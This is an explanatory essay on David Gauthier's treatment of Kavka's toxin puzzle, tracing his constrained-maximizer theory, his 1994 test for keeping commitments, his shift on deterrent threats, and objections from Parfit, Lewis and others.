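# David Gauthier on the toxin puzzle: why he thinks it rational to intend to drink and to drink

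## What is the toxin puzzle, and why did it matter to Gauthier?

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the theory of practical rationality, the part of philosophy that asks what people have reason to do. In it, a person can win a prize by intending to do something unpleasant, whether or not she then does it. Gregory Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, argued that a clear-headed person would find this prize very hard or impossible to win, because she would see that she had no reason to go through with the unpleasant act. Most philosophers agree at least that going through with it would be irrational. David Gauthier held instead that a rational person can form the intention, collect the prize, and then do the unpleasant thing, even though doing it brings no further benefit. He had already developed a theory of rational cooperation, and much of what seems odd in his answer comes from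 that theory.

### The billionaire's offer

An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but wouldn't threaten your life or have any lasting effects. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking, and you are then free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will detect whether you have the intention at midnight, so you can't get the money by pretending.

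The contract also forbids some obvious ways of binding yourself to drink. You may not promise somebody who would refuse to release you that you will drink, sign an agreement that gives your fortune to your least favourite political party if you don't, or hire someone to kill you if you don't. You also may not use hypnosis or arrange to forget the relevant facts. Some of these devices would give you a new reason to drink, and others would cloud your grasp of the situation. Without them, you have to form the intention with a clear understanding of the situation and only the original offer as a reason.

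Kavka tells the rest as a story of mounting panic, but the reasoning comes apart into steps:

1. You get the money only if you really intend, at midnight, to drink.
2. Planning to change your mind afterwards is incompatible with that intention. A person with such a plan at most intends to intend.
3. By the afternoon the money is either in your account or not, and drinking cannot alter which. All that drinking can bring you is a day of illness.
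4. So when the time comes you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Being rational, you will leave the vial alone.
5. You can work this out before midnight.
6. You cannot intend to do something when you see that you will have no reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
7. So at midnight you do not intend to drink, and the billionaire does not pay.

Kavka stipulates that either you are the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers. So you can't avoid the third step by treating your drinking as a sign that you have already won. Some people reason this way about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box or left it empty based on a forecast of what you will choose.

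This result is strange because nothing in the case looks difficult. People form intentions to do simple things all day long, and here you would get a million dollars for forming one. You would gladly have drunk the toxin if the billionaire had offered the million for drinking it, so fear of the toxin doesn't explain your failure to form the intention.

Kavka drew two lessons, one of them about what intentions are. If an intention were an inner performance or an order to oneself, you could watch the clock and issue the order at midnight. He concluded that intentions are better understood as dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and that these reasons lie in features of the act or its possible consequences. A person therefore cannot intend whatever she likes. Her reasons for acting limit what she can intend, much as evidence limits what she can believe.

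The other lesson is that reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it. We judge an intention partly by what having it will bring and partly by whether the intended act makes sense. These judgments usually agree, but in the toxin case they conflict. Kavka thought that the agent must then act irrationally, fail to have the intention that it would be rational to have, or lose some part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can have the money without drinking.

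Gauthier could accept nearly all of this. He agreed that a rational person cannot intend what she believes she will have no good reason to do. But he rejected the fourth step, and in particular the assumption behind it that by the afternoon only the consequences still to come can count as reasons.

### The harvest

Gauthier's favourite example of the problem, adapted from David Hume, involves farmers instead of the billionaire. Gauthier (1994) gives roughly this version in *Assure and Threaten*. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's in a fortnight. You would each do better harvesting together than alone. Your neighbour will help you next week if she expects you to help her in return. Suppose she has helped you and your crops are in. Helping her now would take work and gain you nothing. If you helped, you would still be better off than if you had harvested alone, but you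 would be even better off staying at home.

Ordinarily, next year's harvest and your reputation in the district would give you reasons to return your neighbour's favour. But in Gauthier's example, you are selling the farm and retiring to Florida, where you are unlikely to run into anyone from the community, and you are indifferent to your neighbour. So if you always do what best serves your aims at the time, you will not help her. She can see this too, so she does not help you next week, and you both harvest alone and do worse than if you had helped each other.

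You have no way of convincing her. An insincere assurance won't work, because in the story she is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor deceiver. (Gauthier uses "assurance" for a sincere statement that one will do something. It goes further than reporting an intention, and he chose it over "promise" to keep moral considerations out of the argument.) But you cannot sincerely assure her of help that you know you will have sufficient reason to withhold. This is the sixth step of the toxin argument applied to an ordinary act of cooperation.

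Gauthier rejects the response that harvesting alone is just the best a person like you can do. On that view, somebody who cared about her neighbours, or who lied well, would do better, and there is nothing paradoxical in that. He argues that a lack of talent for deception limits what you can do, whereas being rational is a way of choosing among the things you can do, which include helping your neighbour. If you want your life to go as well as possible, reason without error from that aim, and lose the shared harvest because you reason that way, he thinks the accepted view of how aims give people reasons must be at fault. An opponent can still reply that correct reasoning sometimes leaves you worse off, and that this does not prove it incorrect. Much of the later dispute is about that reply.

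### The constrained maximizer

Gauthier had not always thought that such a gap called for a new theory of reasons. In 1967 he wrote that considerations of advantage alone could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. He withdrew that claim with the words "I was wrong" in *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983), a Tanner Lecture delivered at Stanford a few months after Kavka's paper appeared. In the same lecture he outlined the argument he was then working into his main book, *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

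When everyone pursues self-interest, everyone can end up worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example, each of two people does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, yet both would gain if both cooperated. An individual egoist can reply that this is no criticism of him, because he made the best choice open to him and other people's choices put him in a bad spot. In the lecture, Gauthier answers that a person's way of choosing affects the situations he finds himself in. People who can tell that an egoist will take advantage of them do not cooperate with him, but they do cooperate with someone who is disposed to cooperate in return. She passes up the extra gain from cheating but has opportunities that the egoist never gets. Gauthier insisted that this has nothing to do with building a reputation, and that it would apply even to a person who knew she would face only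 one such situation in her life, so long as she and the others involved could identify one another's dispositions.

In chapter 6 of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier calls these two characters the straightforward maximizer and the constrained maximizer. At each choice, a straightforward maximizer does what he then expects to serve his aims best. A constrained maximizer keeps to mutually beneficial arrangements with others disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would serve her aims better. But when she believes she is dealing with a straightforward maximizer, she behaves like one herself.

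Whether a straightforward or a constrained maximizer does better depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, no cooperation 1/3, and being exploited 0, and that half the people each maximizer meets are willing to cooperate. If those people can't tell what he is like, a straightforward maximizer gets 1 from the willing half and 1/3 from the rest, an average of 2/3. A constrained maximizer who can spot the unwilling averages only 1/2. If everyone's disposition is plain to see, nobody will cooperate with the straightforward maximizer, so he gets 1/3 every time, while the constrained maximizer still averages 1/2.

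Gauthier thought that real people are in between. They are "translucent", meaning that others can detect their intentions and dispositions better than by chance, but not with certainty. He needed this assumption to rule out an obvious rival policy, which is to appear trustworthy but break one's word whenever that pays. Derek Parfit (2001) remarks that this would be even better than being trustworthy. Gauthier replied that we are too translucent to manage it, because we would sometimes fail to hide what we meant to do. He allowed in the lecture that pretence might be the best policy in some circumstances, but denied that anybody could show it to be the best in all of them.

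Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out how Gauthier calculated the translucent case. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to see what he is while he sees what she is, so that he exploits her. Write u″ for the value of cooperating and u′ for the value of not cooperating, with exploiting fixed at 1 and being the victim at 0. Then the two can expect:

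- constrained maximizer: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′
- straightforward maximizer: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Both start from what they would get without any cooperation. The constrained maximizer adds her gains from successful cooperation and subtracts her losses to exploiters. The straightforward maximizer adds what he makes by exploiting. Her total is the larger when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

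If cooperation is worth 2/3 and non-cooperation 1/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. When half the population are constrained maximizers, p must therefore be more than three times q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the ratio is four, and constraint has a slightly higher expected utility, about 0.43 compared with 0.40. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the ratio must exceed eleven, so with the same p and q constraint has the lower expected utility. Even if almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, the ratio must be above two.

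So, on Gauthier's argument, whether constraint is advantageous depends on the people one deals with. He called it an empirical matter whether people can identify one another well enough, and added that the benefits of cooperation give them a motive to get better at it. A harder problem is that the model arguably fits only a single actor who joins a population of people who follow simple rules and are not rational choosers themselves. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, finds this defect even after improving the model to allow for accidental exploitation. The formula does treat r as a fixed fact about one's surroundings, but if everybody chose a disposition at once, r would depend on the choice that the formula is supposed to guide.

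### Why the toxin was a test for him

MacIntosh's outline of the book in *Two Gauthiers?* states the theory's two claims. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with others who have it. The second is that, once one has acquired the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The calculation with p and q supports only the first claim, and Kavka's puzzle bears on the second. If Kavka is right, a person can have overwhelming reason to be in a certain state of mind and no reason to do what it commits her to. The constrained maximizer would then be irrational when she keeps her side of the bargain, and a rational person who foresaw this could not sincerely commit herself to keeping it.

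The puzzle also leaves less room for evasion than the harvest case does. Kavka's scanner detects the agent's intentions, so even a clever liar could not escape the problem. Gauthier's version is closer to the harvest case. A wealthy scholar known for his shrewdness deposits the million at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink at eight the next morning, and Gauthier supposes that you have little hope of outsmarting him. Both men also came to the problem through deterrence, where a threat may be worth making but ruinous to carry out. Kavka's puzzle grew out of a conversation about his 1978 article on deterrence, and Gauthier defended the rationality of deterrent threats in 1984.

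In one respect, though, the toxin is a harder case for Gauthier than the harvest. When you return your neighbour's help, she gets her crops in. She helped you because she expected you to return it, and the arrangement benefits you both only if you keep your side of it. Nobody gains from your drinking the toxin, because the billionaire pays for what you intend at midnight. A constrained maximizer keeps to beneficial arrangements with people like herself, but you let nobody down if you don't drink. The theory in *Morals by Agreement* therefore does not, on its own, make drinking rational. Gauthier needed a principle covering commitments in general, including those that nobody else has a stake in your keeping. The one he proposed in 1994 depends on whether you do better by making and keeping the commitment than you would have done by making none.

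## How does Gauthier argue that drinking is rational?

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier first asks which way of deciding what to do would make a person's life go best, and only then turns to single actions. He does not deny that drinking the toxin, taken by itself, brings only a day's illness. But he claims that an action is rational if the best way of deciding supports it, and that someone who decides in that way would drink.

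He builds the argument for assurances, like the one you want to give your neighbour before the harvest, and then applies it to the toxin. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Your reasons for acting take their character from your aim, which is that your life go as well as possible.
2. Some profitable acts, such as giving a sincere assurance or forming an intention to drink, require you to intend some later action.
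3. If you take yourself to be rational, you can intend that later action only if you think you will have sufficient reason to do it.
4. Suppose you always choose whatever will make your life go best from then on. You will foresee that you would break such commitments, so you can't make them, and you lose what they would have brought you.
5. Suppose instead that you keep the commitments that leave you better off than if you had made none. Then you can make them, and your life goes better.
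6. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, counting both the actions it selects and the actions it makes possible.
7. So it is rational to deliberate in the commitment-keeping way, and not in the way that always looks only to what comes next.
8. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.
9. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you better off than never having formed the intention. So drinking is rational, and because you can see this at midnight, you can intend to drink.

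Kavka could accept everything up to step 5, and step 4 is close to his own argument. The problems are in step 6, where Gauthier evaluates a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, and in step 8, where he lets that way of deliberating determine which actions are rational.

### Making yourself irrational

Gauthier defends these two steps against an imagined objector. The objector first grants that you have a reason to help your neighbour, because helping her belongs to the best course you could choose, but he thinks the burden of helping is a stronger reason to stay at home. Gauthier replies that if this is so, you already know it and can't give the assurance. The objector then suggests that reasons change their weight, so that the plan matters most when you give the assurance and the burden matters most when the time comes to help. Gauthier allows that weights can change. But the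 assurance is about what you will do in a fortnight, so you can't give it if you know that the burden will be decisive then, even if it counts for little today.

The objector then takes a stronger position. He says that returning the help is irrational, but that it is rational to convince yourself that it isn't. You would then give the assurance sincerely, get your crops in, and act irrationally by returning the help, but you would be better off overall. Gauthier says in a footnote that this objector might be Derek Parfit, though he doesn't claim to be reporting Parfit's arguments.

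The objector advises even a flawless reasoner to adopt a way of thinking that leads to an action the objector considers wrong. By contrast, a rule of thumb may help a person who is bad at estimating consequences, but only because it leads her to the right action more often.

Gauthier thinks this view is attractive because of an analogy with belief. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it, and following the evidence is our fallible method of getting to the truth. When a badly supported belief would make your life go better, you may have reason to get yourself to hold it, but the benefit isn't evidence for the belief. The objector treats action the same way, with what Gauthier calls "success" in place of truth. An action is successful if, at the time you do it, it is part of a life that goes as well as possible for you. You may sometimes benefit from deliberating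 in a way that doesn't aim at success, but on this view the actions you then choose are still irrational.

Gauthier replies that there is no reason to think single actions have a standard of this kind. Deliberation serves your aim, which is about how your life goes. So we can judge a way of deliberating by how well your life goes as a result of using it, without first asking whether each action it picks out is successful. If it lets you give assurances that people believe, and they help you as a result, that counts in its favour.

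This doesn't refute the objector, and Gauthier admits that he finds no formal inconsistency in the objector's position. If the objector is right, rational deliberation sometimes defeats its own aim. On Gauthier's account it doesn't, or, as he concedes in a footnote, it does so less. He thinks it is a mistake to accept a self-defeating account when another is available.

Gauthier remarks that the way of thinking he defends as rational is the same one the objector should recommend as a useful form of irrationality. Their disagreement still makes a practical difference in the toxin case. Someone who follows the objector has until midnight to get herself to believe something she now thinks is false, while someone who follows Gauthier only has to accept his argument.

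### Which commitments to keep

Nobody should keep every commitment, however stupid, so Gauthier uses the idea of intentional compatibility to say which ones a rational person keeps. An action is intentionally compatible with your earlier actions if you could have done each of them intentionally while consciously intending the later one. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a ticket to Boston, even if you meant to use it, because you could have bought it with no intention of flying. But withholding help from your neighbour is incompatible with having sincerely assured them of it, because you could not have given a sincere assurance while intending to withhold the help.

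Gauthier first proposes that you should choose the best action compatible with everything you have already done. He rejects this proposal using the example of a foolish promise. You sincerely promise to meet someone tomorrow, whatever happens, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an interview that much of your future depends on. The meeting doesn't matter much, and missing it would be a minor inconvenience to the other person. Breaking the promise is plainly rational, but the proposal forbids it because it is incompatible with having sincerely made the promise.

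Revising the proposal to count only earlier actions that were themselves rational would release you from the foolish promise, but Gauthier shows that it would also release you from too much else. Suppose you offer $100 for something when you should have known that the owner would sell it for $50. She hands it over, and she can neither make you pay nor damage your reputation if you don't. Your offer was not rational, since a lower one would have been enough. The revised proposal would therefore let you keep both the object and the money.

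Gauthier thinks this is wrongheaded because it would leave you worse off, not because of fairness to the seller. If she knew that you would pay only if you still thought, when payment was due, that your offer was the best you could have made, she would be foolish to deal with you. A sale that you both wanted would fall through. You would have done better as a buyer who pays what he offered, even when he offered too much.

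Gauthier concludes that the two cases differ because you would have done better making no promise to meet, whereas you would not have done better making no offer if the object is worth $100 to you. A commitment is foolish in his sense only when keeping it leaves you worse off than if you had made none. It isn't foolish merely because you could have made a better one.

In the test Gauthier arrives at, you first check whether any of your options is incompatible with something you did earlier. If none is, you choose whatever will make your life go best from now on, as everyone else recommends. If some are, you set them aside and estimate how well your life would go if you took the best remaining option. You then compare that with how well you estimate your life would have gone if you had made no commitment of this sort. If your life would go at least as well with the remaining option, you take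 it. If not, the commitment has proved foolish, and you choose freely among all the options now open to you.

Someone who chooses freely can't go back to the baseline, because it belongs to a past that didn't happen. They may still choose to keep their word. Gauthier imagines offering $100 on a whim and regretting it almost at once, when refusing to pay would do more than $100 worth of damage to his reputation. He pays, but only because paying is now his best option. He calls the test a first approximation and expects it to need refining.

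### The toxin in numbers

Suppose the million has a value of 100 to you and the illness a value of −1. It is eight in the morning, you sincerely intended at midnight to drink, and the money is in your account. Refusing is incompatible with that intention, since you could not have sincerely intended to drink while intending to refuse. Drinking gives you 100 − 1 = 99. If you had never committed to drinking, you would have had no money and no illness, for a total of 0. Gauthier concludes that you should drink, because carrying out the commitment leaves you better off than never having made it.

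Refusing would give you 100, but neither of the estimates you compare includes this figure. The cost of the illness therefore makes no difference as long as it is less than the prize. If the illness cost 90, by this test you should still drink and end up with 10, although you could keep 100 by refusing. If you discovered in the morning that it would cost 150, drinking would leave you at −50, below the baseline, and you would be free to refuse and keep the money. If you had known this at midnight, you couldn't have formed the intention to drink.

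In Gauthier's version of the case, you might not be paid even if you intend to drink. Kavka's scanner detects the intention itself, but Gauthier's donor, though shrewd, relies on his own judgement and could be wrong. If he misjudges you and you wake up without the money, drinking would leave you at −1 against a baseline of 0, so you may refuse under the test. A person who knows she will apply the test can therefore form only an intention to drink if she has been paid. That is probably good enough for the donor, but it is weaker than an intention to drink whatever happens.

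A good enough bluff would also win the money in Gauthier's version, and he says that you would prefer to bluff if you could.

### Intending to drink and then refusing

Someone who at midnight sincerely intends to drink, and then refuses at eight, ends up with 100, which is more than anyone else gets. Gauthier accepts that you can intend to drink and then not do so, just as you can give a sincere assurance and fail to honour it. But you can't choose the intention and the refusal together.

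Kavka had already ruled out planning to change your mind. Gauthier adds that you can't plan to reconsider, either. Suppose you decide to form the intention to drink now but reconsider in the morning, with refusal as an option. You are then committed to refusing if refusal turns out to be best. Gauthier thinks this conditional intention would stop you from forming the intention to drink, even if you felt sure that refusal wouldn't be best.

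Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, draws on several of Gauthier's papers to put the point in terms of courses of action, which are plans that you go on to carry out. "Intend and drink" and "don't intend and don't drink" are both courses of action. "Intend and then refuse" is only a sequence of events, because nobody can coherently plan to go back on a present intention. So at midnight you choose between intending and drinking, which is worth 99, and doing neither, which is worth 0.

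Gauthier's argument depends on this exclusion. If you could deliberate in a way that gave you the intention at midnight and released you from it at eight, your life would go better still, and by his own standard that would be the rational way to deliberate. He can say that nobody who understands what she is doing can deliberate like this.

But at eight you have the money, and you can leave the vial where it is. The impossibility of *planning* to refuse shows that Gauthier hasn't overlooked a better plan, but it doesn't make refusing impossible or show that it would be wrong, and it doesn't by itself give you a reason to drink once you've been paid. To show that refusing would be wrong, Gauthier has to rely on the claim that your deliberation in the morning should cover only what is compatible with your intention. He bases this claim on the benefits of being someone who deliberates in that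 way.

### Strapped to a couch

Gauthier knows that his conclusion strikes some people as mad, so he offers a comparison to make it seem less so. Suppose that just before midnight you could have yourself strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth. At eight a time lock would release the toxin, and later another would release you. Suppose also that the donor would accept this as evidence that you intend to drink, and that you had no less unpleasant device available. You would have a miserable night as well as a day's illness, but surely the million dollars would be worth it. If so, Gauthier says, it must be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, since this gets you the same money without the miserable night.

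If the night on the couch takes away another 1, you end up with 98, while making up your mind gets you 99. Both are far better than 0. The comparison shows that a plan that includes swallowing the toxin need not be mad. It also shows an advantage that Gauthier claims for his theory over more cautious ones. On a view like Kavka's, a person who wants the benefits of commitment has to restrict her own later choices to get them. As Levy explains, Gauthier thinks that someone who can stick to a plan by force of rational will gets the same benefits while giving up less.

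The person on the couch, though, has nothing to decide at eight, because the toxin runs down the tube whatever she thinks and she can't end up with 100. Someone who has merely made up her mind still can, and the dispute is about whether she should. Kavka would also deny that making up your mind is a cheaper way to get the money, since on his view a clear-headed person can't do it. And his scanner detects an intention to drink, which somebody waiting for a lock to open may not have. Gauthier avoids this last difficulty by stipulating that the donor doesn't regard the couch as a dodge.

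Gauthier anticipates part of this response. His objector agrees that it is rational to make up your mind to drink, if you can, but insists that drinking is irrational. Gauthier answers that this requires a rational person to outwit her own rationality, and he repeats his complaint that such an account of rationality is self-defeating. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". The couch makes his view easier to sympathise with, but his case still depends on the argument about ways of deliberating.

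### Rethinking the puzzle in 1998

Gauthier returned to the case in "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle", a chapter in a 1998 volume of essays for Kavka. According to Levy, he says there that the puzzle arises because the intention is rational, but not because of the act of drinking or any reason for drinking. We ordinarily think an intention makes sense because the intended act does, but Gauthier had already said in the 1994 essay that in this case the act makes sense because the intention does.

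In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) lists the chapter among the works that accept Kavka's rule against intending what you see no good reason to do. But Gauthier holds that if you form the intention to drink, you will have a good reason to drink, because drinking is part of the best course of action available to you. Rudy-Hiller notes that this assumes it isn't feasible to intend to drink and then not drink.

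The chapter also returns to the contrast between action and belief. In a passage that Levy quotes, Gauthier finds it plausible that the benefits of forming an intention can give you reason to form it and, if all turns out as you expect, to carry it out, even though doing so has drawbacks. He doesn't find this plausible for beliefs, because to believe something is to believe it true, and the benefits of believing that you have reason to drink seem irrelevant to whether you have such a reason.

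This means you can't adopt Gauthier's theory just because believing it would be worth a million dollars. It also raises a difficulty for the objector in his 1994 essay, who wanted you to convince yourself of something false because it would pay. Gauthier allowed in that essay that people can sometimes acquire a belief indirectly, but Kavka's contract forbids hypnosis and arranged forgetting, and there is little time before midnight for slower methods.

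For the same reason, Gauthier needs you to still believe that drinking is rational when the time comes to drink. Levy reconstructs his reasoning from the chapter and related papers. To adopt the plan, you must believe that you will drink, and to believe this, you must believe that drinking is in your rational self-interest. If you reached that belief by reflecting on the plan as a whole, you should still hold it after the money arrives, because you had already taken the money's arrival into account.

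On Levy's account, Gauthier allows you to reconsider or abandon the plan at that point only if you now have reason to believe that you will do worse by carrying it out than if you had never made it. This is the 1994 baseline test, used to decide when to reopen a settled question. Learning overnight that the toxin does permanent damage might well give you such a reason, but noticing at eight that you would rather not be ill does not, because you already knew that at midnight.

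## Which commitments should be dropped, and how did Gauthier's view change?

Under the 1994 test, you may drop a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had made none. Gauthier was much stricter ten years earlier in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality", which is about nuclear deterrence, where failure means war. He held that if forming an intention gave you the best expected outcome at the time, acting on it was rational even after the intention had failed to achieve its purpose.

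MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument for a state that cares only about minimizing harm to everyone. Sincerely intending to retaliate makes an attack less likely, but retaliating after an attack only adds to the harm. As an invented example, suppose an attack does 100 units of harm, retaliation adds another 100, and the intention cuts the chance of an attack from 50% to 10%. The intention then lowers the expected harm from 50 units to 20.

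Gauthier and Kavka agreed that you can't rationally intend to do something irrational. Kavka concluded that because retaliating is pointless, a rational agent could not simply decide to intend to retaliate. Gauthier thought the benefits of the intention made it rational, so retaliating must be rational too. On his view, if the attack comes anyway, the state should retaliate, even though this raises the harm from 100 to 200.

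David Lewis, who set out the paradox in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that actually retaliating would be rational. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answered that the policy doesn't require these actions, because the intention deters the enemy and retaliating contributes nothing to the policy's success. Someone can therefore think the intention worth having, side effects included, and still think it irrational to retaliate.

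Mark Vorobej raised a different problem, which MacIntosh also presses. Even if an action is rational whenever it expresses the best disposition, the best disposition changes, because it is better to be disposed to retaliate before the attack but not afterwards. Gauthier answered that the agent had already allowed for a possible attack when choosing the disposition and shouldn't count it again.

### The lane

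By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind, which he admitted was "somewhat embarrassing". In his new example, you and your neighbour have farms on a lane that leads to the public road, and hers lies beyond yours. She maintains the far stretch, which only she uses, and the two of you share the work on the rest. She now proposes to stop helping with the shared stretch, because you need it and will maintain it with or without her. You threaten to let it fall into disrepair if she stops.

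This is a threat in Gauthier's sense because carrying it out would hurt you as well as her. (Telling her that you won't help with her harvest unless she helps with yours is not a threat, since you would lose nothing by withholding your help.) You would most like to share the work. Your second choice is to do it alone, and the worst result for both of you is a lane that nobody maintains. Bluffing won't work, so the threat has to be sincere.

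Suppose she stops helping anyway. Your threat then commits you to abandoning the lane. But if you had made no threat, she would have stopped helping and you would have maintained the lane alone, which you prefer to having no usable lane. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave you worse off than if you had never made it, so you should drop the commitment and repair the lane. Because you can see this in advance, you can't sincerely make the threat.

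Gauthier thinks that nearly all single threats fail in this way. You never have to carry out a threat that works, so if you have to carry it out, it has failed. An assurance is the opposite. By the time you have to help with your neighbour's harvest, she has already helped with yours, which is what you wanted. The toxin case is like the harvest case. If you wake up with the million, drinking leaves you at 99 on the earlier figures, against a baseline of 0.

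Gauthier's argument against his earlier view is that a threatener who carries out a failed threat ignores what she has learned. She made the threat because she believed it was her best course of action, and she learned from its failure that it wasn't.

This is open to question, because she may have known when she made the threat that it would probably fail. A bet can be reasonable even if you expect to lose it, so losing doesn't show that it was a mistake. Gauthier accepts that the threat may have been reasonable to make. But he thinks her reasons for acting come from the aim that her life go well. He can't see how carrying out the threat serves that aim once she knows that the plan has made her life worse.

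### Bad luck

The 1994 test also rules out some assurances that look like good bets. In Gauthier's example, your neighbour decides whether to help you, and chance then determines how much you gain if you help her in return:

| What happens | She gets | You get |
|---|---:|---:|
| She doesn't help | 9 | 5 |
| She helps and you return it, with good luck (probability 0.8) | 10 | 8 |
| She helps and you return it, with bad luck (probability 0.2) | 10 | 0 |
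| She helps and you don't return it | 0 | 10 |

If you assure her of your help and always keep your word, you can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than the 5 you get without her. But if you are unlucky, helping her leaves you with 0, which is worse than if you had given no assurance, so under the test you should not keep your word.

She can work this out too. The only assurance you can sincerely give is that you will help if your luck is good, which gives her an expected 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. She gets 9 by not helping you, so she declines. You get 5 and she gets 9, although with an unconditional assurance you would have had an expected 6.4 and she would have been certain of 10.

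MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a related case. Another person will make it 80 percent likely that he cooperates first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. You may then have to cooperate even though he has not. MacIntosh points out that this commitment looks like an assurance but has the structure of a threat, and that the new theory therefore allows a rational person far fewer commitments than the old one did.

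A similar problem can arise with the toxin, though Gauthier doesn't discuss it. Suppose the donor fails to recognise one sincere intention in five. Someone who intends to drink whatever happens, and does so, can expect 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × (−1) = 79. On the 1984 view, forming this intention was a good bet, so she should drink even if she learns in the morning that the donor didn't pay. Under the 1994 test she should not drink in that case, so she can intend only to drink if the money arrives.

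Whether she loses anything by this depends on the donor. The neighbour turns down a conditional assurance because she loses when you don't keep it. The donor has no such reason to refuse a conditional intention, since he loses nothing if an unpaid person doesn't drink. But if he insists on an unconditional intention to drink, a person who follows the 1994 test can't win the prize and does worse than someone who follows the 1984 rule.

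Gauthier credits an anonymous referee with raising a further difficulty, which he leaves for another occasion. A commitment might bring the benefit you expected and also some unrelated harm. Suppose the million, worth 100 to you, leads to a lawsuit that costs you 120. You are now at −20 and would be at −21 if you drank. On a literal reading of the test, you could refuse, because either way you are worse off than if you had never made the commitment. But the donor paid and drinking is no more unpleasant than you expected, so it isn't obvious why the lawsuit should release you from drinking.

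### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier thought that the referee's problem could be solved by looking at policies instead of single commitments, and he used the same idea to argue that carrying out some threats is rational after all. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Over the years the policy has gained the firm 30 by deterring competitors, and retaliating this time would cost 5. If this were a single threat, carrying it out would leave the firm 5 below the baseline. But because the firm adopted a policy, the baseline is how it would have done without that policy. After retaliating it would still be 25 ahead, so it should retaliate.

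Risky assurances can be worth keeping for the same reason. If you have a policy of returning help and face Gauthier's gamble at five harvests, with bad luck at one, you get 32 in total, compared with 25 for working alone. So you should keep your word even at the bad harvest. Two people can therefore face the same choice but have different reasons, because one made a single commitment and the other adopted a policy.

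A policy can make some threats rational, but not what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. Such a threat may be so unlikely to fail that making it has the highest expected value. But if it did fail, the loss from carrying it out would exceed everything the policy had gained or could still gain. A rational person would not carry it out, and so can't sincerely make it or adopt a policy that calls for it. This seems to exclude all-out nuclear retaliation, the kind of case Gauthier had defended in 1984.

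Gauthier suggests that the rational response to someone with a policy of threatening may be a policy of resisting threats. If so, even the threats his view permits might never be rational in a world of fully rational people.

These limits weaken Gauthier's complaint that the orthodox view lets rationality get in the way of a person's own aims. He admits in the last part of the essay that his own account sometimes does the same. A sincere apocalyptic threat might save you from serious misfortune, but on his account you can't make one. Going back to the 1984 rule wouldn't help, because you would then carry out the threat knowing it was ruining you.

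Gauthier concludes that no account of reasons can ensure that acting on them will look best at every point in time. His test is a compromise between judging a plan when you make it and judging it when you have to act. Someone who thinks only the time of action matters can fairly reply that, in that case, every theory has some drawback of this kind, and Gauthier has to show that his theory's is the smallest.

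### Parfit's coconut

Parfit wrote his paper in response to another of Gauthier's essays and doesn't discuss the 1994 test, but one of his examples is a problem for it. In it, you and I are alone on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. You try to make me your slave by threatening to set off a bomb. My only protection is to become someone who ignores threats, since you will then see that threatening me is pointless. I become such a person, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Is it rational for me to refuse?

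Suppose I have made myself disposed to ignore threats, and ignoring a demand for my coconut is now about to kill me. On Gauthier's original view, it is still rational to ignore the threat because I had good reason to acquire the disposition, and he accepted this result in *Morals by Agreement*. According to Parfit, Gauthier later moved to a weaker principle, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. I no longer believe this about my disposition, so I can hand over the coconut.

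Parfit then changes the story so that I would have died some time ago if I hadn't learned to ignore threats, perhaps because I would have obeyed a fatal order. Acquiring this disposition made my life go better, so the revised principle still supports refusing. To rule out the thought that death is better than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed and I will soon be free if I give you the coconut. He thinks it would plainly be rational to get rid of the disposition now. If so, it can't be rational to act on it and die merely because it was useful in the past.

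The 1994 test appears to give the same bad result. If I had never committed myself to ignoring threats, I would already be dead. Dying today is no worse than already being dead, so the commitment passes the test and I should refuse.

Gauthier has a possible answer in a footnote to the 1994 essay, where he accepts that people can reasonably change their minds when their situation turns out significantly different from what they had reasonably expected. That could apply to me, because I adopted my policy to avoid slavery and didn't expect a rescue party. But to use this answer, he would have to let people reconsider more freely than he does in his later work, as Levy describes it. Even that wouldn't let the toxin drinker change her mind, because she finds nothing at eight that she didn't expect at midnight.

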